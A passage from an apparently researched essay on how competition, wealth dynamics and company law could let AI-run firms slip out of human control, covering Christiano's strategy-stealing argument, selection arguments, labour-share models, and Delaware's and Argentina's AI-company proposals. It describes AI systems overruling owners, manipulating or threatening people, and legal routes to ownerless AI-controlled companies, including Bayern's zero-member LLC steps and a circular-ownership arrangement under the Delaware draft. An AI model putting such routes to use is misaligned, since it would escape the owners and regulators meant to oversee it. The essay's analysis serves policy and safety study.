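The freight example depends on numbers that could easily differ. Having people approve every decision would ruin Loyal Freight at a price of $82 per pallet, but not at $86. Many firms can afford extra costs because they have a good location, a trusted name or long contracts. Loyal Freight could also have people approve only one decision in ten. If that cut the cost of approval to 50 cents per pallet, the firm would still make $1.50 per pallet at $82.

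Approval may also pay for itself. If unchecked decisions lead to lost pallets and lawsuits that cost Stray Freight $6 per pallet, its true cost is $86 per pallet, and it becomes the firm that loses money. But this is true only if Stray Freight has to pay for the damage it does.

Loyalty to shareholders doesn't protect outsiders from harm. Suppose the firms can dispose of old batteries safely for $4 per pallet, or dump them in a river and do $15 of harm to people downstream. A system that pursues only its owners' profit will dump them. If Loyal Freight's owners insist on safe disposal, its costs rise to $84 and it loses $2 per pallet at a price of $82. Competition then favours the firm that ignores human interests, even if both firms obey their owners perfectly. The owners may suffer too. One commenter pointed out to Christiano that a person's shares can gain value through actions that poison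 her.

This problem and its usual remedy are both much older than AI. If the state charges $15 for the harm, dumping costs more than safe disposal and both firms stop dumping. The state could likewise require human approval at every freight firm. Both firms would then have costs of $85, the price could not stay below that for long, and neither would lose business to the other. Customers would pay a little more for freight.

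A rule like that works only if firms can't escape it. Stray Freight might move to a country with no such requirement and keep its $80 costs. In one version of Critch's production web, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or decline in importance. Delaware and other places already compete in a milder way for company registrations.

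A government can limit the damage by applying its rule to everyone who sells in its territory, wherever they are registered. Governments of large markets can do this more easily, because few firms can afford to stay out. However, inspectors can check a truck more easily than they can establish whether a person abroad approved a decision.

Commenting on Critch's post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the major powers would let the race continue to human extinction, since they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. Like Davidson, he expected truthful AI advisers to warn the few leaders who would have to agree to stop it, and he thought their countries could afford to give up some growth. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers.

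Critch was less confident. In 2021 he put the chance that humans would go extinct this century through such a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. These are personal guesses, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years as computer scientists became more willing to discuss the dangers.

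Shulman's argument is stronger for extinction, which no government wants, than for a slow loss of control, where advisers may never be able to tell a president that this year's decision is the fatal one. Governments have cooperated badly on climate change, where the harm is also gradual and every delay saves money.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Loyal Freight can keep up with Stray Freight because it can do everything its rival does and then give the proceeds to people. Christiano generalized this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

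Christiano applies this to influence over the future. Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people can copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, each 1% that people hold should do as well as the AI systems' 1%. People would then keep about 99% of the influence. They could decide later how to use it, as long as they gained influence that is useful for many purposes.

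He calls this an assumption because it can fail, and he lists ways in which it might:

- People may not know how to build AI systems that are both capable and loyal. They would then have no equally good system with which to copy the others. The rest of the argument depends on solving this problem.
- People need air, food and safety. An AI system that needs none of these could make threats that people can't make in return.
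- An AI system might talk people out of what they want, while its own goals stay fixed.
- AI systems may care more about the distant future and save more. Christiano thinks this would give them a one-time advantage without changing the basic competition.
- AI systems may be more willing to take reckless risks. He considers this a small problem, because causing extinction by accident is much harder than causing it on purpose.

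Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the post with Christiano, argued that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. The most useful resource in 20 years might be something that an owner sees no reason to buy today, such as rights to a technology with no current use. If her AI system follows her wishes, it leaves the opportunity to a rival, but if it overrules her for the sake of her long-term interests, she stays competitive and is no longer in charge. She can reduce the problem by giving the system a budget and a broad instruction to preserve her options, but then she has to trust its judgment about what those options are.

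The assumption also puts few limits on how people divide their 99%, so it doesn't rule out the extreme concentration of wealth that Davidson expects. People who kept their share could still waste it by fighting one another.

### Selection over the long run

Some writers think competition over many generations would eliminate human values even if people began with loyal machines. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms in 1950. He pointed out that markets can end up full of profitable firms even if no manager knows how to maximize profit, because the unprofitable ones close.

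In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how selection would affect minds that can copy and modify themselves. Humour, music, love and games may have helped our ancestors survive or impress one another, but nothing guarantees that they will remain useful. In one of his scenarios, minds replace their own abilities with better modules bought from specialists, until perhaps no conscious minds are left. In another, minds stay conscious but work without pause, because those that take time off make fewer copies of themselves.

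Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. He considers the objection that pleasures that consume resources may survive because they advertise an individual's wealth or talent, as a peacock's tail does. He replies that future minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources, for instance by letting others inspect them. He thinks the only lasting protection is a *singleton*, a single authority at the top of the world order that could tax or restrict the fastest-growing ways of life. A singleton would stop the competition, but everyone's future would then depend on who controlled it.

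The economist Robin Hanson shares much of the reasoning but is less alarmed by the result. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines software copies of human brains. Anyone can copy a good worker, so wages fall to little more than the cost of running a copy, and most of the population descends from fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Hanson thinks many of them would still find their lives worth living. In his 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*, he describes the present as a rare period in which wealth has grown faster than population, so people can keep habits that do nothing for their survival. He expects selection to remove such habits eventually.

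Selection can work on firms only if the successful ones pass on what made them succeed. Human firms do this badly, because a new manager can abandon what worked under the last one. This is a good reason to doubt that markets today select for ruthless companies. The reason is weaker for automated firms, because a company could copy the system that runs its best branch to a thousand others overnight.

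Competition would also favour firms that ignore human interests only if selection were strong compared with everything else that affects survival. Denmark's foundation-owned companies have outlasted many rivals, although nobody gets rich by pushing them to earn more. People and AI systems, unlike animals, can also anticipate selection, so an owner who wants to build concert halls can save at the same rate as her most single-minded competitor for a century and build them afterwards.

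The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about that last reply. He asks whether good values, such as caring about beauty or preventing suffering, can compete with what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. He assumes for the sake of argument that people have solved the technical problem of alignment. The owner who plans concert halls must at some point spend her savings on building one, and her wealth then grows more slowly. If she puts off building forever in order to keep up, she uses her money just as an owner with locust-like values would.

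Suppose a person spends some of her wealth on concert halls, so it grows more slowly than the wealth of firms that ignore human interests. How much this harms her depends partly on whether she can keep what she has. If property is easy to defend, the firms may become much richer than she does, but she still gets her concert halls. She may eventually lose everything if the richest party can seize whatever it likes, even if her wealth grows only slightly more slowly.

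## How a small share of wealth could become a large one

The owner who builds concert halls falls behind because she spends money that her rivals reinvest. How far she falls behind depends on the gap between her growth rate and theirs and how long it lasts. The same arithmetic applies to people as a group if indifferent entities own some of the world's wealth.

### The arithmetic of shares

The following model is only an illustration. It comes from no published study, and its growth rates are not forecasts.

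Some of the world's wealth serves people and grows at a rate of g_H a year. The rest belongs to indifferent entities and grows at g_E. Each rate is the return on that wealth minus whatever its holders consume or pay out. If both groups earn 7%, but people spend 5% of their wealth each year and the entities spend nothing, then g_H is 2% and g_E is 7%. The entities' wealth grows 5 percentage points faster without their investing any better than people do.

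If the entities' wealth grows at a continuous annual rate g_E and people's wealth at g_H, the ratio of the entities' wealth to people's grows by a factor of e^((g_E − g_H)t) over t years. If the entities start with 1% of all wealth, the ratio starts at 1 to 99. They own half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99)/(g_E − g_H) years, or about 4.6/(g_E − g_H).

| Gap in growth rates | Years to own half, starting from 1% | Years to own half, starting from 0.1% |
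| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 460 | 691 |
| 2 points | 230 | 345 |
| 5 points | 92 | 138 |
| 20 points | 23 | 35 |

If these entities' wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, starting with a tenth as much adds only 46 years to the time they need to reach a given share. The early decades also look harmless, because the share takes 48 years to grow from 1% to 10%, and then 44 more to reach half.

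In this example, people's wealth grows by 2% a year, so after 92 years they have about six times as much as they started with. They lose relative influence, but they are worse off in absolute terms only if the prices of the things they need rise faster than their wealth.

Suppose that a fraction τ of the entities' wealth passes to people each year, for example through taxes, fines or dividends. If s is the entities' share of all wealth, it changes each year by about s × [(g_E − g_H)(1 − s) − τ]. The share stops growing when it reaches s = 1 − τ/(g_E − g_H), where the term in square brackets is zero. If the gap between g_E and g_H is 5 percentage points and τ is 2%, the entities' share levels off at 60%, and it takes about 190 years to reach 50%. With the same τ and a gap of 20 points, it levels off at 90%. If τ is larger than the gap, the share shrinks towards zero.

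### Where the model could go wrong

Whether the gap in growth rates lasts for decades depends on its cause. If the entities grow faster because they find bargains that people overlook, they will run out of bargains as they come to own most things. If they grow faster because they spend less, the gap will not shrink as they get larger. People could close it by spending less, but they would have to give up some of what they want the wealth for.

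Indifferent entities may also be bad investors. Stray Freight, whose managing system builds warehouses that nobody asked for, earns nothing on empty ones. An entity with any goal besides growth also has to spend money on that goal eventually, which slows the growth of its wealth, just as spending on concert halls does for their owner.

For centuries, foundations have had the advantage of being able to outlive their founders. Yet Johnson's 2018 *Global Philanthropy Report* counted only $1.5 trillion in foundation assets, well under 1% of the world's household wealth. Foundations spend money on their purposes, and some have lost their fortunes to war, inflation or bad trustees. Their record suggests that a fund rarely grows much faster than other wealth for long, at least when humans manage it.

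The transfer τ is also uncertain, because a state that depends on a few automated firms for its revenue may be neither willing nor able to collect the tax.

Wealth can also leave people's control even if both pools grow equally fast. Suppose that each year 0.1% of the wealth that serves people stops serving them, because founders leave companies to automated foundations or boards lose track of what their companies do. The entities' share then rises from 1% to about 10% in a century. At 1% a year, it rises to about 64%. This kind of transfer may be the more realistic danger, since it doesn't require the entities to be good at investing or to save more than people do.

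Finally, the model leaves out wages. A household might have $500,000 in shares, earn $60,000 a year from work, and spend all its wages. If it reinvests the 6% return on its shares, its wealth grows as fast as that of an entity with the same return. If it loses its wages but still spends $60,000 a year, it has to withdraw 12% of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows 12 percentage points more slowly than the entity's. Automation might double the return on shares to 12%, but the entity would earn that too, so the gap would remain. Cheaper goods would help more, because the household could live equally well on less. Wages therefore help people keep their capital, even if they already own a lot of it.

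### How much people would still earn from work

The *labour share* is the part of national income paid for human work. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries, leaving 60% to 80% for labour.

Large changes in the next few years are possible but far from certain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and hardly affects unemployment. The other two assume substantial and extreme change, respectively.

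The longer-run models cover the case in which machines become able to do all work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks of varying complexity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation takes tasks away from people compared with how fast investment in new machines makes the remaining workers more productive. If there are always more complex tasks for people to move into, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever.

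In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers initially receive 66% of income. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, because automation displaces workers faster than investment can create work for them. The economy then grows by 18% a year.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but not about the labour share. He assumes that computers can eventually do any job and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing food and energy is probably work of this kind. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. People may keep some other jobs for themselves, such as in hospitality or live performance. In either case, nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them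 with computing power. Total pay therefore levels off while output keeps growing, and the labour share falls towards zero.

Labour's share of income could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that eight billion human brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all the world's computers. In his model, though, the share could fall well before computers caught up if AI needed much less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

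Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a place without AI and produced goods in the old way. They could still earn what they earned before, so a competitive economy that uses labour efficiently must pay them at least that much to stay. The argument works only if the group doesn't need anything that the AI economy also uses. If the group needs land to grow food, it has to outbid the operators of data centres and solar farms.

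He replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". People own these factors today, but they might not go on owning them. If indifferent entities bought the land, those entities would collect the rent.

Trammell and Patel also expect the labour share to reach zero. They argue that investing in more machines has so far lowered the return on each one, because there weren't enough workers to use them all, much as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Investment therefore raised wages. With robots that need no workers, a shortage of workers would no longer lower returns, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

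The economist Brian Albrecht calls a fall in the labour share to zero a "knife-edge" in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). It requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task or that capital grow faster than labour forever. In the second case, new machines must always earn enough to be worth buying. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear, and savers might want another 3% for waiting, so new machines would have to return at least 33% a year no matter how many already existed. If the return ever dropped below that, investment would only replace old machines, and capital might end up with 70% or 80% of income. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) similarly finds that even when machines eventually take over every task, all income goes to capital owners only under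 a certain condition.

Albrecht makes a good case against assuming a labour share of exactly zero, but a small share would protect people only a little. In the illustrative model, saved wages limit the entities' share in the same way as τ does. Suppose total wealth is five times annual income, people save a tenth of their wages, and the growth gap is 5 points. With a labour share of 60%, people add 1.2% of total wealth to their pool each year, and the entities' share levels off at 76%. With a labour share of 25%, it levels off at 90%.

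### Inequality among people is a different problem

Most research on automation and wealth is about inequality among people. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's richest and most patient investors to own almost everything. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

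All of this would happen within the wealth that serves people. Even if a single family owned the world, indifferent entities would own none of it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier than it is now, as long as democracy lasted, because governments would no longer need to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work.

A reader of their essay objected that AI systems, rather than rich families, would end up with the capital. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* makes the same argument. Like Duvenaud, it compares today's owners to aristocrats who held land but missed out on the new wealth from industry.

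Index funds don't fully solve this, because they cover mainly large, established firms. Some of the fastest-growing new firms need so little outside money that investors get only a small part of the gains. Trammell and Patel add that the share of American corporate capital in private firms, which most savers can't buy into, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. People currently own those firms too, so wealth would pass out of human ownership only if AI systems had some way to keep the gains for themselves.

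### Patience and good forecasts

Economists have for decades studied the related question of whether markets gradually move wealth towards those who make the best decisions. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient investors, those who make accurate predictions survive. Blume and Easley extended the theory in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), finding that if people can trade on every possible event, only patience and beliefs decide who survives in the long run. The share of consumption held by those who don't survive shrinks towards zero.

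Suppose two investors bet against each other every year on whether demand for vans will rise, which it does in 60% of years. One knows this, and the other thinks the chance is 50%. Each divides her money between the two outcomes according to her beliefs. The ratio of the better forecaster's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when demand rises and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it doesn't. The logarithm of this ratio increases by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02, each year, so the better forecaster's relative wealth grows by about 2% a year. The other investor can make up for this by being more patient, for example by spending 3% of her wealth each year while the better forecaster spends 5%.

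An indifferent entity could forecast better than people and be more patient. With honest AI advisers, people could match its forecasts. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* suggests another defence, since it gives conditions under which investors with differing beliefs can survive by learning from the market's consensus. But advisers can't make people patient, because preferring to enjoy money this year isn't a mistake that better advice could correct.

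The result depends on being able to trade on every event. In real life, nobody can buy insurance against all future inventions or sell a lifetime of wages in advance. Blume and Easley found that when such markets are missing, patience and accuracy may no longer decide the outcome. Someone who wrongly expects a disaster might save so much that the mistake makes her rich. They later added that even where the theory applies, meeting the known conditions for survival doesn't guarantee survival.

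In the basic setting with complete markets, the outcome is also efficient in the economists' sense that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. People who spend most of their wealth early may get just what they want, but their descendants, who had no say, may own very little.

Trammell and Patel add another factor, the willingness to take risks. Suppose someone can bet on the van market at even odds, knowing that demand rises in 60% of years. If she stakes a fifth of her wealth each year, it grows by about 2% a year in the long run. If she stakes two fifths, it slowly shrinks, and if she stakes everything, she is ruined the first time she loses. The *Kelly rule* gives the best stake for long-run growth by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will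 almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

A patient family's heirs may still spend the fortune, so Trammell and Patel expect more people to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the money quickly. They also expect foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of wealth. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this rule will hardly slow their growth if automation pushes returns to several times that rate.

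Inequality among people could turn into wealth that nobody controls, because the surest way to stop future heirs from spending a fortune is to give them no control over it. If the fortunes that grow fastest are the ones no living person can redirect, competition among families will favour something close to an ownerless entity, even if every founder meant the money to help people.

### Production without human customers

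Perhaps indifferent entities could never take over most of the economy, because somebody has to buy what they make. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* traces this idea to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford. The argument is that if machines replace most workers, few people can afford the machines' products, so sales collapse and the owners have no reason to produce anything.

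In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek rejects this reasoning as a fallacy. Shops that sell to ordinary households might well close, and the economy could go through a severe slump while it adjusted. But income that doesn't go to workers goes to someone else, who can spend it. If an automated firm buys steel to build more robots, the steelmaker has a customer.

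Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, says that people and machines both *absorb* resources, which they use to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that both supply work in return. Economists usually describe the two differently, saying that people consume and that firms invest in machines. In Korinek's terms, people absorb food and schooling, and machines absorb electricity and repairs. A machine can absorb resources in this sense without having feelings or legal rights.

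He calculates that people absorbed 68% of American spending in 2018 through consumption, and machines absorbed 18% through investment. Government spending, which he treats as shared, made up most of the rest. He thinks the figure for machines is much too low, because firms record most of what they spend on computer systems as an ordinary business cost. The figures show that a large part of demand already comes from firms buying equipment. But nearly all of that investment was ultimately for the benefit of people, so it doesn't mean that an economy for machines had already begun.

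In his model, machines can help people even if the two compete for scarce resources. In the simplest version, output depends on land and on the combined work of people and machines. If land receives a third of all income, people benefit from machines only when machines produce at least 1.5 times as much as people do for each unit of upkeep. Above that level, machines produce enough to cover their own upkeep and leave something over for people.

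The surplus goes to whoever owns the land. If people own all of it, machines receive just enough to keep running, and Korinek says they could equally well be described as property or as "emancipated but broke". If machines own all of it, people receive only enough to survive. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he lists ways machines could increase their share of wealth, including greater productivity, greater patience and force.

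If machines keep getting more productive, the model predicts that both human wages and the human population will fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

- People keep all the ownership rights, and machines get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources, such as farmland, that people need to produce what they consume.
- Machines need something that only human workers can help make.

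Horses met none of these conditions when tractors arrived. They could still pull a plough, but their work no longer paid for their feed and the land it grew on, and America's horse population collapsed. Korinek argues in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI* that a trade can benefit both sides and still not pay enough to live on. He is answering economists' common argument that people will always have something to trade, because even a highly productive partner gains from specializing.

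People, unlike horses, own the land and make the laws. The danger in Korinek's model also depends on resources that nobody can make more of, and these don't yet limit the economy much. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and they think this share may stay low for a long time. They expect it to rise eventually if robot factories and solar panels fill the world.

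The computer scientist David McAllester is more hopeful in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026). In his model, nobody works or manages anything, but people still decide what the economy produces by choosing what to buy. He builds on work by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that prices can coordinate production even of goods that consumers never see.

Suppose people will pay $20,000 for a car, and everything in it except the engine costs $12,000. An engine is then worth $8,000 to the car factory, although no household buys one separately. If people stopped wanting cars, engines would become worthless and the engine factory would close. In McAllester's model, the best production plan is one in which every active process breaks even at prices derived this way and no idle process could make a profit. So machines could run every step from mining to car sales and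 still make what people want.

McAllester and Korinek disagree less than it seems, because they make different assumptions about who has money. McAllester defines the economy's purpose as serving human buyers, so an engine has no value if it goes into a machine that nobody wants. But if an entity indifferent to people also has money and wants engines for its own vans, the engine factory stays open whether or not people want cars. As such entities account for more of total spending, human purchases have less influence on what the economy makes. McAllester also sets aside the greater weight of rich people's purchases, though he notes that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. His model describes the economy at one moment, and he asks whether an automated system that pursued its goal over time might drift from what people want.

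*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes one way this could happen, based on a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some are "mutants" that copy themselves more than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from normal machines. Prices then fail to direct resources to their best use, even in a competitive market.

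The arithmetic of wealth shares also applies to self-replicating machines. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is a mutant, and mutants multiply 5% faster than normal machines in each generation. Mutants would make up half of all machines after about 142 generations, or about 12 years if a generation lasts a month. But if inspectors found and scrapped more than about 5% of the mutants in each generation, the mutants' share would shrink.

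## Whether the law lets a company exist with no human behind it

An indifferent entity can build up wealth openly only if the law lets it own things. A vehicle registry won't list an AI system as the owner of a van, but it will list a company, and a company can do whatever its AI system decides. Legislators wrote company law on the assumption that every company has people behind it. If the statutes don't require those people, a company run by an AI system could legally exist without them.

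### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already allow a *limited liability company* (LLC) with nobody in it. The owners of an LLC, called members, can write an operating agreement that replaces many of the rules in the LLC statute. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

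An owner who wanted to use Bayern's method for her delivery business would take these steps:

1. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member and puts the vans into it.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She resigns as a member and names no successor.

Although the software would still not be a legal person, the company would be one, and it would own the vans and act on the software's decisions.

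The obvious obstacle is that an LLC without members normally dissolves. Under a uniform act that many states have copied, this happens after 90 consecutive days. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. He also suggested a fallback in which two LLCs become each other's only member, so neither is ever without one.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), arguing that LLC statutes don't give software an indirect route to legal personhood. The uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the company's members, which is hard to apply to a company that has none. Courts haven't settled the question, but a judge deciding a case about a memberless company with a lot of money would have good reasons to side with Scherer.

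Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern's conclusion and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that companies controlled by software would do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. He also pointed out that American states don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move its registration elsewhere if one state tightens the rules.

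LoPucki's warning holds up even if Scherer is right about the statutes. Someone could remain a member on paper and sign whatever the software sends them without question, and the company would look normal to the registry. Finding out who is behind an American company also became harder in March 2025, when the US Treasury dropped a requirement for domestic companies to report who owns or controls them.

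### Blockchain organisations

Some states already let software take part in running a company. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers. Its members usually hold digital tokens. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. It must be possible to update the programs, and a DAO that takes no action for a year dissolves. A second Wyoming law, for nonprofit DAOs, requires at least 100 members. Under both laws, DAOs still have members, although software can automate their decisions.

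If a DAO's members don't register it under a legal form, a court may treat it as a general partnership, which would make them personally liable for its debts. A federal court in California found that a DAO could count as one in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case that PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would go further and make an AI agent the manager by law. It would create the *Artificial Intelligence Company* (AIC), first as an experiment. A lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the act, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. In December 2026 it was still a draft, and lawmakers expected to consider it after they returned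 in January.

An AIC has exactly one member, which must be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. The member chooses the agent, can change its abilities and training, and can read every record the company keeps. The member can also dissolve the company at any time and take whatever is left after it has paid its debts. In the terms used for the delivery company, the member has the residual claim and most of the residual control.

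The member can't run the business day to day, except while replacing a missing agent, for which the draft allows 30 days. The operating agreement can't change that. Either the agent or the member can order profits paid to the member, and neither has to. An inattentive member could therefore leave a growing sum under the agent's management for years, but she could take most of it out whenever she noticed.

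In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds AI for legal work, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Under the draft, however, only the member may bring a lawsuit in the company's name to enforce its rights.

The draft also blocks Bayern's route to a company with no members. A member who dies, goes bankrupt or loses the capacity to act automatically stops being the member. An AIC with no member dissolves without a 90-day wait, and this rule cannot be removed. The last member's legal representative may then sell the assets, pay the creditors and distribute what remains.

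### Who pays when an AIC does harm

The member must put in enough cash at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and must keep it that way. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount. If that minimum were $100,000 and the AIC had debts of $400,000, it would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or securities nearly equivalent to cash. The AIC must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

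Suppose this AIC has $600,000 in assets and its agent sends out vans with faulty brakes, causing $5 million of damage. The victims and other creditors can claim the $600,000, but the member doesn't owe the rest just because it owns the company. Courts sometimes make owners pay when a company was only their tool. The draft rules that out if the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred.

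However, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which includes conduct it should have known was illegal. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

Another clause makes the protection less certain by requiring the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized. Creditors can enforce this duty. After the accident, the AIC has $5.4 million in liabilities, so its assets would have to exceed $5.5 million. Read literally, the clause requires the member to pay the company more than $4.9 million, which is most of the damage. But the draft also protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause controls, and if it chose the duty to add capital, the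 member could have almost no protection.

The shield matters more here than in an ordinary company because an AIC has no human manager to sue. Shareholders in an ordinary delivery company usually don't pay for its accidents either, but the victims can sue a manager who personally ignored a warning about the brakes. The draft leaves an AIC's member answerable for its own conduct, so victims could still argue that the member carelessly chose a dangerous agent, but that would often be harder to prove than that a manager ignored a warning.

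The draft does make it easier to show what the company knew. Suppose an agent bills a hospital for parcels that nobody delivered. A court would presume that the AIC knew every fact its agent stored or could derive from its abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a careful person could have foreseen. These presumptions are demanding for a system trained on much of the internet. They would help when a fraud is spread across so many employees that nobody seems to have known about it. But they apply only to the agent and the company, so they wouldn't send anyone to prison.

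### The sandbox

At first, AICs could exist only in a *regulatory sandbox*, an experiment in which the state can exempt companies from some of its laws while officials watch. The experiment would last 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to finish its test. State agencies could refuse exemptions from the rules they enforce. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, and AICs could not engage in banking.

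A committee with ten voting members would approve applicants, who would have to show that they could shut down their agents. The Secretary of State, who promotes the idea, would have a great deal of power over how the state tests it. She would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the capital minimum. She or someone she chose would also run the programme and could stop a test on several grounds, including harm to the state or its residents. Rejected applicants and companies that the committee shuts down could not appeal to a court. Most of the records would be secret, but the committee would have to publish a final report.

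The draft may exclude the customers the experiment is supposed to help. An AIC in the sandbox could test its service only with a *counterparty*, which the draft defines as an entity, and an individual is not an entity. Read literally, the draft would let a sandbox AIC deliver parcels for a shop but not for a household. Yet the subcommittee working on the rules wants participants that help Delawareans, for instance in education and healthcare, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The counterparty could be a school or hospital, in which case individuals would be affected without dealing with the AIC directly, or the drafters may have overlooked the problem.

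### Could a chain of owners end in nobody?

Barring one AIC from owning another prevents the simplest chain of ownership, but the draft doesn't restrict who owns an AIC's member. In the sandbox, the member has to be a Delaware entity, so at least one organisation would always sit between an AIC and any human owner.

Suppose a founder owns an ordinary LLC called Parcel Holdings, which is the sole member of Parcel AIC. She then sells Parcel Holdings to Parcel AIC, so each company owns the other, much as in Bayern's fallback. No AIC is a member of an AIC. Parcel Holdings is still Parcel AIC's sole member, so Parcel AIC's public certificate doesn't need to change.

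The member's powers, such as choosing a new agent or dissolving the company, now belong to Parcel Holdings. If nobody else manages Parcel Holdings, its decisions are made by its owner, which is the company that the agent manages, so the agent in effect supervises itself. The duty to add capital also becomes worthless, because Parcel Holdings owns nothing except the company that would need the capital.

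The Delaware General Assembly draft does not ban this directly, but several of its provisions guard against it. Buying Parcel Holdings would have to fit Parcel AIC's stated purpose, the sandbox committee could ask about ownership, and a judge could dissolve the AIC for cause. The member must also designate an individual to act for it, but in the circular arrangement that person could be an employee who has no stake in either company and takes her instructions from the agent.

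The founder could also give Parcel Holdings to a purpose trust, or to a foundation in another country. The chain of ownership would then end with trustees instead of an owner. How much the lack of an owner matters depends on whether the trustees make real decisions, as the directors of Denmark's industrial foundations do.

The draft prevents anyone from creating an ownerless company directly, but it does not block indirect ways of doing so. An AIC has little time to accumulate wealth in those ways during the supervised two-year test. The danger would be greater if Delaware later made AICs permanent and reused the ownership rules without requiring every chain of ownership to end in a living person.

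### Argentina's bill

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill would create *automated companies* in article 14 and regulate DAOs in articles 258 to 265. The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, is its main defender.

In Argentina, article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers any type of company in the law if it pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The article doesn't mention removing shareholders, and an automated company would still have the owners that its type of company requires. The wording therefore doesn't support the several reports that have described companies with no shareholders, including The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without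 humans* (2026), which calls human shareholders "optional rather than required". The same article makes the company liable, with its own assets, for harm its systems cause.

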